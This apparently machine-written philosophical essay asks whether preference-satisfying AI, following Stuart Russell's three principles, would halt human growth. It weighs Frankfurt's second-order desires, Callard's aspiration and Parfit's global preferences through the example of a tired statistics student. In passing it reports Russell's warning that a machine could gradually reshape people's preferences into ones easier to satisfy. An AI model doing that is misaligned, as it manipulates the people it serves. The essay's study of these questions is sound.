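# Second-order desires for self-improvement as a defence of preference-satisfying AI

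## The charge that AI would halt human growth, and the reply that people want to grow

A preference-satisfying AI aims to bring about what the people it serves prefer. Part of its appeal is that people, rather than engineers or machines, decide what a good life contains. The worry is that people often prefer ease, and that an AI capable of supplying it might let them stagnate, safe and content but no longer gaining abilities, knowledge or better values. Defenders reply that people also want to learn, grow and face challenges. An AI that served all their preferences would therefore help them do these things, and would sometimes withhold help so that they could.

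### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has worked out a detailed version of the proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
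2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell wrote them against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a designer fixes an objective and the machine optimises it. This goes wrong when the objective leaves something out. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *Human Compatible*, Russell gave the example of sending someone out for coffee. Any human assistant understands that the errand does not justify emptying the boss's bank account or walking 300 miles across a desert. The request expresses a small part of a much larger set of preferences, and Russell wants machines to serve the larger set.

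The assistance game expresses the idea mathematically. In the simplest case it has two players, a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, which assigns a value to how things turn out. The robot must maximise this function without knowing it, so it starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function the human might have, and revises those probabilities as the two interact. Several results follow under suitable assumptions. A robot that is unsure what the human prefers has no incentive to resist being switched off, because the human's reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is doing something unwelcome. Even a robot that knows nothing about the human's preferences will take what Russell calls "empowering" actions, which widen the set of actions open to the human. This does not guarantee against stagnation, because people can gain options without gaining abilities,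 as when a perfect translation device lets a traveller do more in Lisbon without learning any Portuguese.

The strength of the charge depends largely on what "preference" means. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell defines preferences as rankings of "lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and a complete future includes everything that will happen. On this definition, a craving for cake matters only through how the person ranks futures that include both the cake and the consequences of eating it. An AI that just gratified each want as it arose would therefore fail by Russell's standard.

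No one can buy such a machine yet. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell reported that researchers had an assistance-game system running in Minecraft, where it works out what a player is building and helps build it. He said such systems were "some distance away" from being able to replace ChatGPT or Gemini. The dispute over stagnation is therefore mostly about a proposed design, although a version of it also applies to the chat assistants people already use.

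### The charge

If the design works, a powerful AI can meet most of what people want at any given moment, with little effort on their part. People acquire most of their abilities through effort, and they make much of that effort because they need the result. Without that need, they may stop making the effort and become idle and dependent on the AI.

The charge is that AI could halt human growth even if it worked as intended and nobody meant any harm. The classic illustration is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and nobody has useful work. Although Russell is the main defender of preference-satisfying AI, he takes the story very seriously. In a June 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he called such a future a disaster and listed it alongside nuclear war and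 the destruction of the climate.

Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, extended the charge in his introduction. He asked how children who never have to do anything will become informed enough to work out what they want AIs to do. On this view, stagnation is a problem for how the proposal works, as well as an unwelcome result of it, because under the three principles the machine takes its direction from people. If those people know less and less about the world, their preferences become a poorer guide, even to their own lives, but the machine will still follow them.

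### The reply

In the 2020 interview, Russell replies that the first principle already covers this case. He says that human beings "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled" or to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities. The machine exists to realise human preferences, including this one. A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes decline to tie a person's shoelaces and leave them to do it, as parents at some point do with a child.

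Wiblin found the parent-child comparison patronising. Russell largely agreed, saying that people are not the machines' children and do not want to be, but he knew of no better model in nature or society. The comparison also misleads about when a machine may withhold help. A parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces overrides what the child wants for the sake of what the child will need. Russell's machine may hold back only because the person, weighing one whole future against another, prefers to stay capable. If the machine is right about that preference, it is following the person's wishes, but otherwise it is imposing self-improvement on an adult who wanted help.

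Russell can credit people with a preference for growth, even though they so often choose the easy thing, because he distinguishes elsewhere in the interview between "what we do and what we prefer". His example is climate change. People burn fossil fuels, yet they do not prefer an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable for centuries, and he suggests that AI could help them notice the discrepancy and change course. The reply to the charge of stagnation needs the same gap between conduct and preference within one person's life. The gap is plausible, but relying on it is risky, because someone who can explain every instance of laziness as a lapse from a deeper wish to grow has made that wish very hard to disprove. Russell offers no evidence for this wish in the interview, and he goes on to doubt that the habit of learning would survive once learning had lost its practical use.

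Wiblin offered a more optimistic version, in which AIs might design entertaining ways to teach the many people who already learn out of curiosity things that are of no use in their jobs. If people enjoy learning, an AI can help them grow without refusing them anything. The hard cases are those in which a person wants to be able to do something but does not currently want to do what it takes.

### A student, and some terms

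A student is taking a statistics course because she wants to understand statistics, and she has told her AI assistant so. Tonight she is tired, the problem set is due in the morning, and she asks the assistant for the answer to the last question without the explanation. Giving her the answer would be a shortcut, meaning the AI would produce a result she would have learned from producing herself.

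Philosophers sort desires like hers by what they are about. A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as rest after a long day. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Someone who dreads exercise but wishes he looked forward to running has one, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an influential theory of the person on such cases. The student's desire to understand statistics is first-order, and so is her desire to have the answer tonight. If she also wishes she felt more like working through the problem, that wish is second-order. People who say they want to improve themselves may mean either kind of desire, so "the wish to improve" here means any standing desire to learn, grow or be challenged, and "momentary want" means what a person wants at the point of choice.

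Economists sort preferences by the evidence for them. A stated preference is what people say they want: a man tells his sister that he would like to spend his evenings reading. A revealed preference is what people's choices are taken to show that they want: on nineteen evenings out of twenty the same man watches videos, and an observer concludes that he likes videos better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers have taken over the second way of thinking. The commonest formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

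P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is the utility the person attaches to outcomes, E is the average over what might happen, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random; as β grows, the person almost always takes the option with the highest utility. The formula allows for mistakes, but only scattered ones. With two options and β at zero or above, the chance of picking the worse one is never more than half. If each of the man's evenings is treated as a separate choice, the odds of nineteen to one can only mean that videos have the higher utility for him. The model cannot represent him as someone who would rather be a reader and fails at it nearly every night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that such models miss the systematic ways in which people depart from what would be best by their own lights.

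In his third principle, Russell counts as behaviour not only choices but also requests, commands, inaction and anything people have ever written down. The student's remark about wanting to understand statistics and tonight's request are therefore both evidence about her preferences, and the assistant has to weigh one against the other.

### Six premises

For the reply to work in the student's case, and in general, six things have to be true:

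1. People have the wish to improve.
2. The wish has a better claim on the assistant than a momentary want that conflicts with it.
3. An assistant can recognise the wish.
4. The assistant can act on the wish when the two conflict.
5. Doing so produces real growth.
6. The wish lasts.

The reply fails if people do not want to grow. An AI could then satisfy every human preference and still produce Forster's world, with the approval of everyone living in it. It is also possible that only some people want to grow, or that people want to improve at only some skills. The student may care about statistics and be happy never to learn to cook. The reply would then apply to her learning statistics but not to her learning to cook, which may be acceptable but is less than critics of preference-satisfying AI were asking for.

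The student's wish to understand statistics is not enough if it has the same standing as her want for the answer. Giving her the answer would then be as faithful to her preferences as coaching her through the problem, and if strength of feeling decides, her want for the answer tonight may prevail. Defenders need a reason to rank the wish higher. That reason cannot be that learning is good for her whatever she prefers, because this appeals to a standard other than her preferences. More and better data about the student will not settle which of her wants ought to count.

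An assistant that cannot tell when someone wants to learn will give finished answers to people who hoped to work them out, and lessons to people who only need a number. People's behaviour can easily mislead it about what they want. In *If We Succeed*, Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player preferred to lose. A machine that reasoned the same way about the student would conclude from her request for the answer that she does not care about statistics.

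The premise that the machine will act on the wish to grow fits poorly with the rest of Russell's design. The assistant may know that the student wants to learn, and she may still insist on the answer. A machine built on the three principles generally defers to human control and lets people switch it off, which is a large part of what makes it safe, but this also leaves it little power to keep refusing her. She can also turn to another assistant that does not refuse. Russell sees a related danger in what people will choose to build. He writes in 2022 that the machines may "volunteer to stand back", but that exertion is tiring, and people may short-sightedly design systems that care a little less about humanity's long-term vigour and are a little more helpful. He calls this a very slippery slope. If he is right, the reply could be correct about the machine he describes but not about the machines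 people actually get.

The assistant satisfies the student's desire to improve only if she improves. Suppose it gives her hints instead of the answer, and she works through them but remembers nothing a week later. She has had a worse evening and is no better at statistics, so the assistant has served neither of her wants. The same is true of help that makes her feel she is progressing but gives her no new ability.

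The last premise is that people will keep wanting to grow. A preference-satisfying AI follows preferences as they change. If a student's wish to improve fades over years of living with a very capable assistant, an assistant that respects the wish today will stop encouraging her once it has gone, so her stagnation is only delayed. The AI may even contribute to the change. Russell warns that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and a student who no longer wants to understand statistics is easier to satisfy than one who does.

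Each premise looks fairly safe on its own, which can make the whole argument seem stronger than it is. If each of the six premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 26 per cent. These figures are only a caution, since most of the premises can be partly true. For example, an assistant might recognise the wish to grow in most learners and help half of them.

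Even if a premise fails, AI need not lead to stagnation. People might keep growing for reasons unrelated to how their assistants work, and designers might give assistants a goal other than satisfying preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the second option. They reject what they call the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as the proper target for AI, and argue that a general-purpose assistant should follow a shared ideal of what a good assistant does. Such an assistant might coach the student because good tutors coach, whatever she preferred that night. Anyone who defends AI this way gives up the claim that satisfying people's preferences would be enough to keep them growing.

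## What people want when they want to improve themselves

The reply's first premise is that people want to improve themselves. But "I want to learn statistics" can express several different desires, and an AI could satisfy some of them without teaching the person anything. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these desires comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1971).

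### Frankfurt's account of the will

Knowing that a person wants to do something tells us very little about him. As Frankfurt points out, he may feel no pull towards it, may not know that he wants it, or may much prefer to do something else. Frankfurt therefore singles out the desire that actually moves a person to act, and calls it the person's will. A will in this sense differs from an intention, because someone may firmly intend to work this evening and still go out if the desire for company is stronger than the desire to work. When the statistics student asks her assistant for the answer, her will is the desire for the answer, whatever she intended earlier.

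Frankfurt thinks only human beings form desires about their own desires. Other animals have desires too, and he allows that some may even deliberate. A person with a second-order desire may want only to have a certain desire, or may also want to act on it.

To illustrate merely wanting to have a desire, Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to feel a real craving, which means feeling some inclination to take the drug, but he does not want to take it. He may sensibly arrange beforehand that he cannot act on the craving if it comes. Wanting to want something therefore need not include wanting to do it. Holton gives a more everyday case in *Free Will XII*, lecture notes on Frankfurt. Someone might wish he wanted to give all his money to charity, because the desire would show him to be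 an excellent person, and yet think it would be terrible to actually give it away.

At other times a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and his example is a man who wants to be motivated by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man must already want to concentrate, at least a little, since he could not coherently want to act on a desire he does not have. If he still wants to concentrate but reads the news instead, his second-order volition is unsatisfied. An ethics handout, *Responsibility* (2023), contrasts the doctor with a police informant among drug dealers, who may be so anxious to pass for an addict that he wants an addict's desires to govern what he does.

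Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can sometimes act wantonly. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates being addicted. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his volition is that the desire to refrain should prevail. When it does not, he can say that he took the drug against his will. Scanlon describes his condition as an internal unfreedom that is bad from his own point of view. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires but does not care which is stronger. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

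Three students could likewise ask an assistant for the answer to the same problem. One hates giving in, another has never thought about it, and a third likes being someone who takes the easy way and would be alarmed if she became keen to learn. The comparison with addiction is limited, because each of them could do the problem if she tried. But the assistant receives identical requests, even though only the first student has a volition that favours learning.

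Even if every person has second-order volitions, some people may not want to be better than they are, as the willing addict shows. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. They need not rest on a moral view, and people can form them capriciously, so a person can endorse her own laziness. A person can also have conflicting wishes about her desires. A student may wish she were more diligent and also wish she were more easy-going. If she cannot decide between the two, then on Frankfurt's view she has no volition about how to spend tonight for an assistant to serve. Other people want to be studious and already are, without any struggle, and they need little from an assistant beyond good materials. We cannot work out from a theory of the will how many people there are of each sort.

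### Four wishes

With these distinctions in hand, the student's wish to improve could be any of four things:

- A wish for a result. She wants to know statistics. This is a first-order desire, and she gets what she wants once she knows the subject, however she came to know it.
- A wish for a motive. She wants to enjoy studying, or at least to feel like doing it. This is a second-order desire, and she gets what she wants once she feels the pull, even on evenings when she does something else.
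- A volition. She wants her desire to study to be the one she acts on tonight. She gets this only if she studies, and does so because she wants to learn.
- An aspiration. She has glimpsed something in the way her lecturer looks at data, and she is trying to become someone who cares about it, although she could not yet say what it is.

Many people have several of these desires at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can have one without another. A man who wants to speak Portuguese with his grandchildren may not care whether he enjoys verb tables. A woman who would like to be the kind of person who reads philosophy may, like Holton's would-be philanthropist, want only the motive, in which case an assistant that drew up a reading programme for her would have misunderstood her.

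Withholding help may not satisfy the volition. Suppose the assistant refuses to give the student the answer, and she works the problem out only because she has to hand something in. She has done the work and may have learned from it, but she was motivated by fear of a bad grade rather than by her desire to learn, as she had wanted. Refusing her satisfies the volition only if her desire to learn is strong enough to get her through the problem once the easy option is gone. Russell suggests that a good machine would sometimes stand back, but standing back can produce the right behaviour without the motive the person hoped to act on.

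### Aspiration

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, describes people who work to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells one of the book's examples, about two students in a music class whom he names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and does not care whether he comes to see the point of music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would turn down any way of getting one that did not also help her to appreciate music. She cannot yet explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, a reward that someone who already loved music would not need.

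Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she says that music is valuable in itself, she claims a greater love of it than she has. If she says that she wants the grade, she sounds just like Brad. Citing both reasons does not help, because that would describe a music lover who had oddly signed up for a music appreciation class. Callard argues that Jane acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she does not yet have. This single reason combines what appeals to Jane now, such as the grade, with the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds.

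Jane wants to want to listen, but Callard thinks that describing this as a second-order desire misses what is going on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict sides with one of his desires and disowns the other, whereas Jane is trying to move from one way of hearing music to another. Callard also denies that people can acquire a value by approving of it, since they have only their existing values to judge by when they assess themselves. Concluding that she ought to love music would not make Jane love it.

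Jane could go further and act on her conclusion. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and her example is a person who wants to live more healthily and joins a gym, expecting to develop an inclination to exercise. That person wants to acquire a motive because it would serve a value she already holds. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show that self-cultivation cannot give anyone a fundamentally new value. If the new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out what those values imply. If it does not, she acquired it through luck or outside influence, and the change was not her own doing.

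Callard avoids the dilemma by changing which self sets the standard. In self-cultivation, the present self decides what the later self should be like, whereas in aspiration the later self has the value, and the present self's efforts succeed or fail by its standard. The aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and gradually understands her better. Jane's present desires can still bring about the change, so causes don't have to run backwards in time, but whether those desires are good ones to have depends on what music is like for someone who appreciates it.

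Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) concludes that learning to value something new cannot be analysed as satisfying the values one already has. If that is right, an AI whose only goal is to satisfy preferences has a problem. Jane can still rank complete futures, as Russell's definition of preference requires, and put those in which she loves music near the top. But she ranks them with an understanding of music that she considers poor. She may be unable to tell a future in which she hears what is in a symphony from one in which she has merely grown fond of concerts, in which case an assistant could not learn from her ranking which of the two to help her towards.

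Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs any special kind of reason. He used to detest running but liked some of what came with it, such as being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, he noticed new pleasures in it, and he eventually loved it for its own sake. Ordinary desires gave him enough reason to start, and he had more reasons later. He also points out that people only partly understand their goals in most of what they do. For example, Jane can at least say that music seems valuable to her, that she would like to understand why, and that people she respects love it.

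Katsafanas's view is more encouraging for defenders of preference-satisfying AI, because an assistant could find enough in Jane's present desires to justify getting her to continue. But his own example shows the limits of this approach. He came to enjoy holding himself to a course of action despite pain, which he had not noticed at the outset. An assistant that worked only from his original reasons could have met most of them with long walks in steep country. Even if aspirants act on ordinary reasons, their present preferences are a poor guide to what they will be glad to have found.

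### Four offers

An assistant far more capable than any that exists could make the tired student four offers. It could implant a full understanding of statistics in her brain overnight, edit her motives so that she looks forward to problem sets, tutor her patiently through the last question, or give her the answer she asked for.

| Offer | Result: to know statistics | Motive: to enjoy studying | Volition: to act tonight on the desire to study | Aspiration: to come to care about something she cannot yet describe |
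|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted knowledge | Met at once | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Edited motive | Met later, if she goes on to study | Met at once | Met, if the new motive is strong enough | Not met by the edit itself |
| Patient tutoring | Met gradually, if the teaching works | Perhaps met, as studying gets easier | Met, if she works because she wants to learn | Helped, if she does her share |
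| Finished answer | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The finished answer gives the student what she wants at that moment but satisfies none of her wishes to improve. It would suit a student who is happy to take the easy way, and would even satisfy her volition. It would also suit someone who never wanted to know statistics and only wanted some data analysed. People often say they want to learn something when they want what the knowledge would let them do. A traveller who says she wishes she knew Portuguese may be content with a translation of the menu.

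If the student only wants the result, the implant is the best of the four offers and tutoring would waste her time. She would not be stagnating either, because she would have gained knowledge. But the implant would not satisfy her volition, because she would have nothing left to study and her desire to study could not move her to act. Whether she minds will depend on why she wanted to be diligent. She has lost nothing if she only wanted to be diligent in order to learn statistics, but if she wanted to be someone who does her own work, the assistant has taken away her chance to do so.

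The implant would also do little for an aspirant. Jane could wake up knowing all of music theory and still need chocolate to sit through a symphony. The machine could implant the love of music as well, but she would then have acquired it the way people acquire an ulcer or an inheritance, to use Callard's comparison. Callard is surely right that this would not be aspiration, but it is less clear that Jane would have grounds for complaint. She rejects getting good grades without appreciating music, but the example does not show that she would object to gaining that appreciation effortlessly. A more serious difficulty is that someone must choose exactly which value to implant. Jane does not understand the value well enough to choose, so the machine would decide what she cares about.

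The edited motive does well by Frankfurt's standards because, if it is strong enough, the student acts tonight on the desire she wanted to act on. Frankfurt sees nothing incoherent in someone or something else being responsible for a person's having the will he wants. Holton likewise suggests that a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his desire for cigarettes, as the best way to quit, still acts of his own free will afterwards. But the machine could produce the same harmony by leaving the student's laziness alone and editing her volition, so that she no longer minded taking shortcuts. Her will would match her volition just as well, though she would have stopped growing. The smoker, by contrast, wanted the change before it happened, so a defender who accepts edited motives has to ask what the student wanted before the edit as well as whether she is at peace with herself after it.

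The edit is less useful to an aspirant. It can give her a taste for something she can already name, such as doing problem sets, which makes it a very fast form of self-cultivation. Thomason, in a review of *Aspiration*, describes how people become parents gradually, by imagining it, watching other people's children and making uneven progress, so that the moment of decision is only one part of a longer change. Someone whose motives are edited overnight skips the period in which she would have learned what the change involved.

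Patient tutoring is the only offer that could serve all four wishes, though it guarantees none of them. The tutor finds out where the student got stuck, sets her a smaller version of the problem and lets her finish the real one. Studying then takes less effort, so even a weak desire to learn may keep her going. Practice may also make it more enjoyable, as it did for Katsafanas with running. Tutoring is also close to the help Callard thinks aspirants need, because good teachers assist their pupils' own efforts and cannot normally replace those efforts.

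Even so, a tutor who drills students for the exam helps Brad but not Jane. Callard adds that aspirants rely on the people around them to love the things they are struggling to love, and it is unclear whether an AI could fill that role. It might be enough for the AI to show a student what a good statistician notices in a scatterplot, or she might need to meet someone who is excited by it.

### Why wanting a challenge is coherent

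People also say that they want to be challenged. They can give a preference-satisfying AI this instruction without contradiction, even though a challenge keeps a person, at least for a while, from something she wants. Frankfurt's doctor wants to crave the drug and also wants the craving to go unsatisfied. He can want both because they are desires for different things. In the same way, the student can want on Sunday that her request on Tuesday night go unmet.

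On Sunday the student prefers not to get the answer even if she asks for it on Tuesday, because she expects to learn more that way. On Tuesday she asks for the answer and prefers to get it. She would contradict herself only if she held both preferences at the same time, all things considered. The assistant cannot satisfy both, and logic does not determine which it should choose. Philosophers dispute whether the higher-order desire should have greater authority.

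Sometimes a person wants a challenge without wanting any of her later desires to go unmet. Katsafanas gives the example of a skilled athlete who wants opponents capable of beating him and also wants to win. Tying his shoes together would make the game harder and playing against children would let him win, but neither would satisfy him, because he wants opponents who are hard but possible to beat. An opponent who secretly let him win would deprive him of the win he wanted. A student enjoying a hard problem is in the same position. She wants to find the answer herself, so an assistant that holds it back isn't denying her anything she wants.

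The difficulty also has to be of the right kind. An assistant that responded slowly or explained things badly would make the student's evening harder without giving her a challenge she cares about. Some people value difficulty for its own sake, as players of games do, and others only for what it teaches them. The implant would spoil the fun for the first group but suit the second.

### Which wish the reply needs

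The wish to be motivated does little to help the reply with its hard cases, where someone wants an ability but not the work of acquiring it. This wish best fits the phrase "second-order desire for self-improvement", but an AI could satisfy it by making a student feel keen while she learned nothing. People can also learn without such a motive, since many learn things they never enjoy studying.

Defenders need the wish for a result, because without it the student has nothing in particular to get better at. On Russell's definition of preference, that wish might be enough by itself. If she ranks futures in which she knows statistics above futures in which she has had easier evenings, the assistant has a reason to coach her that does not depend on any second-order desire. But giving her one answer on one night makes almost no difference to whether she ends up knowing statistics. An assistant that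 judged each evening separately could give her the answer every time, and she would reach the end of term knowing very little. It would have to compare whole terms to avoid this, and even then it would have no reason to reject an easier route to the same knowledge if one existed.

A student with a volition that favours learning wants to act on her desire to learn, even as she types her request for the answer. An assistant that coaches her supports the desire she already wants to prevail, so the defender can distinguish coaching from the parental kind of overruling that Wiblin found patronising. The reply therefore works in the hard cases only if people have volitions that favour learning. Since a volition presupposes the desire it favours, such people already want to learn. People usually reveal much less than this when they say they would like to improve. Someone who says he would love to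 play the piano may want only to be able to play, or only to be the sort of person who practises.

Even if everyone had such volitions, they would answer only part of the charge of stagnation, which includes no longer gaining better values. A student's volition in favour of learning can rest entirely on values she already holds, so she could keep gaining knowledge and still care about exactly the same things. To answer the rest of the charge, defenders also need people to have aspirations, and an AI that can help with them even though people's present preferences do not specify what they are aspiring to.

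## Whether a desire about one's desires should outrank a momentary want

Even if the statistics student has a volition that favours learning, an assistant still needs a reason to side with her desire to learn, and Frankfurt's theory does not provide one. The theory is about which desires are a person's own. It leaves open whether she is better off when those desires prevail and whether anyone else ought to help them do so.

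Philosophers have often used such theories to decide when to leave people alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar view in the 1970s, thought a person's decisions deserve protection from interference if they stem from her values and commitments, but not if they conflict with them. The student's request seems to conflict with hers. But a reason to discount her request is not in itself a reason to give her a lesson instead, and a stranger who overheard her would owe her neither an answer nor a lesson. A preference-satisfying AI, however, aims to bring about what she prefers, so it has a reason to coach her if coaching would satisfy her preferences better than the answer would.

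The fact that a second-order volition is a person's own does not show that it should outrank a momentary want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on views like Frankfurt's, a person's higher-order attitudes need not be especially rational or well informed, and their origin does not matter. A man may fully endorse his desire to perfect a system for beating roulette. The desire is his own in Frankfurt's sense, but helping him with it would do him no good.

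### Parfit's addict

The philosopher Derek Parfit offers a better case for priority. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares two ways of judging a life by how far it fulfils the person's desires. A summative theory counts all her desires about her own life. It adds a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, weighted by the strength of the desire, and the total measures how well her life goes. A global theory counts only her preferences about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

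Parfit tests the two theories with an imagined offer. He will inject you with an addictive drug, and you will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes very painful if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, but he will always give you as much of the drug as you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and your life will otherwise go on as it does now.

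You would probably refuse Parfit's addictive drug, and if he injected you anyway, you would probably go on regretting it. But the regret might be mild, and the morning desires are intense. Suppose, using invented figures, that each fulfilled craving counts for 10 and each day of unwanted addiction for −2. After a year you are 2,920 points ahead, so the summative theory implies that Parfit has done you a favour. He finds this implausible, and so will most readers. The global theory avoids this conclusion by counting only your preference not to be an addict. Parfit thinks it reasonable to ignore the morning cravings because you already took them into account when you formed that preference.

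An assistant that added up the student's satisfied desires could go wrong in the same way, because if she is tired often enough, her wants for finished answers may outweigh her one wish to understand statistics. The assistant could even raise the total by making her want answers more often, as Parfit raises yours by giving you cravings. On the global theory, only her preference about how the term as a whole goes would count.

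Parfit's other example is closer to what critics fear from AI. He imagines choosing between fifty years of happiness, love and great achievements, and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the second life lasts long enough, its small satisfactions add up to more than the first life contains, but Parfit would still prefer the first. People who recoil from Forster's world probably have a similar preference, which no number of pleasant afternoons in the machine's care would outweigh.

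Parfit considers a rule that uses second-order desires, on which a desire does not count if the person would prefer not to have it. This rule would discount an addict's cravings, but it would also discount the desire of someone in agony to be out of that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, since she would then not be in pain, so the rule absurdly implies that her agony is not bad for her. A student with a migraine may likewise wish that she did not want to lie down, and her assistant should still take the migraine seriously. On Parfit's account, a student's wish to learn has priority because it covers more of her life, and a first-order wish can do that as well as a second-order one.

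Preferences in Russell's sense rank complete futures, so they are about as global as preferences can be. The defence therefore depends on whether people really have global preferences and whether those preferences should outrank momentary wants.

### Why the larger preference should win

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that second-order desires deserve priority. He argues that Parfit's drug example may not be possible as described. If you badly want an injection, know that you are getting it and go on wanting it throughout, the experience is pleasant on Parfit's own theory of pleasure. The drug looks much like morning coffee, which a friend might introduce you to without harming you. Calling it an addiction makes it sound bad, although Parfit has removed nearly everything that makes addiction bad. You still wish you were free of it, but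 Heathwood sees no reason why that weaker wish should outrank the stronger desires you satisfy every day.

This is a good objection to Parfit's example but a weaker one to the student's case. Parfit stipulates that the drug leaves the rest of your day unchanged, so your only reason against taking it is that you dislike being addicted. The student has a further reason against getting the finished answers, because she will not learn statistics if she keeps asking for them. The assistant should therefore give weight to her wish to learn, even if it need not give any to a mere dislike of one's own cravings.

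Heathwood also complains that "global" is hard to define. An addict can consider this morning's injection as a whole, and the student can consider tonight as a whole and conclude that she wants to go to bed. A defender might answer that the student considers more when she forms a preference about the term, including tonight's tiredness, whereas she may leave out the exam when she forms one about tonight. But this holds only if she was realistic about the term. If she enrolled in September without imagining a week with three deadlines, she did not take nights like tonight into account.

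Even a realistic preference may change with the life a person leads. Parfit's addict wishes to be free of the drug whether or not he takes it, so his case is easy to judge. Parfit also describes choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would be glad of whichever he chose. He says the better evening is the one he would be more glad of. By that test, free evenings would be better for a student who would be mildly pleased to have learned statistics but delighted to have spent her evenings free of it.

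Heathwood extends the point with an imaginary billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to you, but he also offers a drug that will gradually make you want them all. The new life would fulfil far more of the desires you would come to have. Heathwood accepts that it would be better for him, but he would turn it down and does not think that irrational. Defenders of preference-satisfying AI will not want to accept that the new life would be better, since a machine could then benefit the student by making her content to know nothing. Their defence is secure only for people who would prefer to have learned however their lives went.

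Preferences about the whole can also conflict with preferences about the steps towards it. Heathwood shows this by making Parfit's long, drab life the end of a series that starts with the fifty excellent years. The next life is twice as long and each year is about 95 per cent as good, so its total value is 1.9 times as great. Most people would prefer it. Enough repetitions of this step lead to the drab life, with each life preferred to the one before, and Heathwood concludes that the drab life is better than the excellent one. Similarly, a student might let her assistant do slightly more of her work each week in return for a free evening, approve of every exchange, and be dismayed in June by how much it was doing. An assistant that asked her only about the next exchange would have her consent throughout. It would also need to ask how much of her work she wanted it to be doing by June, and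 her answers might conflict.

### Watson's objection and the regress

Defenders could return to the idea that the student's volition has authority because it is about her other desires. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) makes what is still the standard objection, that second-order volitions are themselves just desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without explaining why that desire should prevail. Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his first-order desires he acts on, and Watson asks why someone could not be equally indifferent to her second-order desires. The student may not care that she wants to be moved by the desire to learn.

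If a second-order volition needs a third-order desire behind it, that desire will need a fourth. Frankfurt saw this problem in his 1971 paper and said that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, leaving no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since refusing to go higher does not explain why one may stop. In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. A person can check the result, then check the check, without end, but she may reasonably stop when she is confident that further checks would give the same result. He now said that a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating.

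The comparison is only partly convincing, because a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it. The student's confidence that she wants to be studious can't be correct in that way unless there is some fact about what is worth doing. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt tried again, saying that the person need only be satisfied with the desire. By satisfaction he meant the absence of any inclination to change how things stand with her. Since this is not a further attitude, it needs no endorsement of its own, and the regress does not begin. But people can be satisfied in this sense because they are worn out. At eleven at night the student may have no inclination to change anything about herself, including her want for the answer.

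The philosopher Michael Bratman appeals to plans and policies instead. On his view, a plan is more than a strong desire because it settles what a person will do later and lets her base other decisions on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that accounts of this kind rest on the idea that a person persists through time and that her plans help to make her more than a sequence of mental states. If the student has a policy of trying every problem for half an hour before she asks for help, she has already decided how to treat tonight's want. This is the most useful of the replies for a defender, since the student can tell an assistant what her policy is. But people sometimes adopt foolish policies, and even sensible ones allow exceptions.

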